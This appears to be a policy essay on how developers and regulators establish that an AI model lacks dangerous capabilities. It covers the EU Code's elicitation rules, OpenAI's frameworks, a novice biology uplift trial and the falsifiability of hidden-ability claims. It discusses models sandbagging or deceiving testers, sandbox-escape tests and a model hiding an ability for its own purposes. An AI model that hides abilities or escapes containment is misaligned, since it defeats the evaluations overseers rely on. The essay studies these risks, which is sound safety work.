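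Companies that sign the Code have to claim that their models cannot do certain things. For each of four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), they define tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They have to support this claim with at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, for example by fine-tuning it or changing its tools and computing budget. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools it is likely to have in real use.

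Under the Code, testers should also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal numbers and the version with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 working days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Engineers should look for software bugs and refusals that make the model seem less capable than it is. Independent outside evaluators must normally run tests as well.

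Before releasing a model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report on how it elicited the model's abilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report also explains what safety margin the company has allowed for under-elicitation and which foreseeable conditions would undermine its conclusion. The company has to update the report if the model gains new tools or a larger computing budget, or if evaluation methods improve materially. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months. Six months would be too long for the invented claim about company networks, unless one of these changes triggered an earlier update.

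A company can follow the Code and still miss an ability, because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods but doesn't require anyone to measure how often those methods work. An exemption also lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This saves effort, but a quick benchmark may be a poor way to find an ability that needs careful elicitation. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see only a summary, so outsiders may be unable to estimate how often a company's methods detect an ability.

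### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. If a model might be sandbagging, testers must either overcome the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound based on results without it. For example, if the model's scores without sandbagging seem to lie between 20% and 35%, OpenAI would plan for at least 35%.

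AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. This is right, but a low score then can't show by itself that the model is below a threshold. Somebody has to judge how much higher the model could score. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice.

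In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices, still based on its Preparedness Framework, fit the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework too. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can meet it without claiming that the model is incapable of something dangerous by showing that safeguards would contain a dangerous model.

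Anthropic and Google face the same duties under the AI Act as OpenAI, whatever thresholds their own frameworks set. Song and colleagues cite all three companies' commitments as examples of rules that make major deployment decisions depend on risk assessments. Outsiders need published details to weigh those assessments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reporting with the Code's elicitation rule. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in the cyber tests and scores for success within five tries in some of the weapons tests, which help readers judge the computing budget and the number of attempts.

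Anthropic's top-ranked reason for placing Mythos 5.1 below its AI research threshold was its staff's daily experience, which is harder to weigh. If such expert use had a 50% chance of revealing the capability when it was present, not seeing it would lower the probability that the model has it from 0.3 to 0.18. That is a much larger drop than ordinary use would produce, but the remaining probability is still more than twice what a failed strong search would leave.

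### Acting without proof

OpenAI's handling of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, shows what a developer can do when it has no convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

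The company acted before it had seen Astra do these things, relying on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert opinion. It tightened security, paused internal work with the model that fell short of the new controls, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

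Acting this early makes sense when a wrong claim of inability would do much more harm than the precautions. If treating a Critical model as harmless would do 50 times as much harm as the precautions, they are worth taking whenever the probability that the model is Critical exceeds 2%. That probability is still 8% after a strong search fails. But Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a company that accepted this overhead for every remote possibility would waste a great deal of computing.

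Nobody can strictly rule out any ability in any model, so saying that an ability can't be ruled out is informative only if a company says it selectively. OpenAI did, since it had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. But its announcement gave no test scores and no probability below which it would consider the Critical level ruled out. Outsiders could see that OpenAI was worried, but they couldn't judge how worried they should be.

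Anyone who relies on stronger controls is also claiming that the model can't escape them. OpenAI tests this claim by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they run. If the models fail, that is evidence that they can't get out of that sandbox with those tools, but it is only weak evidence about how well they could attack other systems. The strength of the evidence again depends on whether the search would have found a way out if there was one.

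### What a model can do and what a person can do with it

The Critical level in cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human intervention. But a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Tests of the model alone can't show whether it has reached a threshold like this. Even if a model knows a laboratory procedure perfectly, it may be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. And a person using a model can do things the model can't do alone, such as handle a pipette.

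Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models.

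The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model. The main measure was completion of all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was not significant.

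Other results were more favourable to the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group (P = 0.059). People with models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis devised after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore best fit a modest benefit, but they are also consistent with no benefit.

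The trial had limited power to detect an effect on its main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Given that chance of detection and a 5% false-positive rate, someone who had thought a doubling was 30% likely should lower their estimate only to about 22% after a non-significant result.

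It is also unclear how much the models limited the participants' results and how much the participants' use of the models did. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have spotted the errors or asked better questions, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts could put the same questions to the same models to find out which of the DNA errors came from poor prompts.

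Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills will all improve. They also didn't test experts, who might gain more or less than novices, or a complete project, since they supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but poor evidence that those models lacked the knowledge to help a more skilled user.

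### Whether hidden abilities are unfalsifiable

A critic may feel that this caution unfairly favors people who believe in hidden abilities. Whenever a search for an ability fails, they can say that a better prompt, a larger budget or a little more training would have succeeded. No finite number of failures can refute the claim that some untried method would work, so the claim seems unfalsifiable.

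The objection is right about claims that set no limit on effort or resources. But someone who believes a model has an ability can make a claim that testers could refute, for instance that three engineers with the weights, a month and $50,000 of computing could get the model to break into one network in ten. If three independent teams try, and each would have an 80% chance of success if the claim were true, the chance that all three would fail is less than 1%. The EU Code requires testers to match the people likely to misuse the model, which suggests a natural limit for such claims. An ability that only a government could bring out may not matter to someone worried about petty criminals.

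In terms of the Bayesian calculation, someone who says after every failed search that the search was too weak is claiming that its detection rate was close to zero. They should say so before the search is run and name a search that would change their mind. If they think no search would be strong enough, they imply that criminals could not find the ability either, which leaves little reason to fear misuse.

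Stating how much effort went into the search doesn't fully answer the critic, because the amount spent is a poor guide to what a search will find. The Morse code trick costs nothing, yet a team could spend $50,000 on other methods without thinking of it. Asking several teams with different backgrounds to search, or paying the public for discoveries, reduces this problem more than giving one team more money. A model that hides an ability for its own purposes is a harder problem, since it might use the ability even if nobody else could find it. A failed search is then evidence only about what other people could do with the model, and the developer needs safeguards that would hold even if the model were more capable than it appears.
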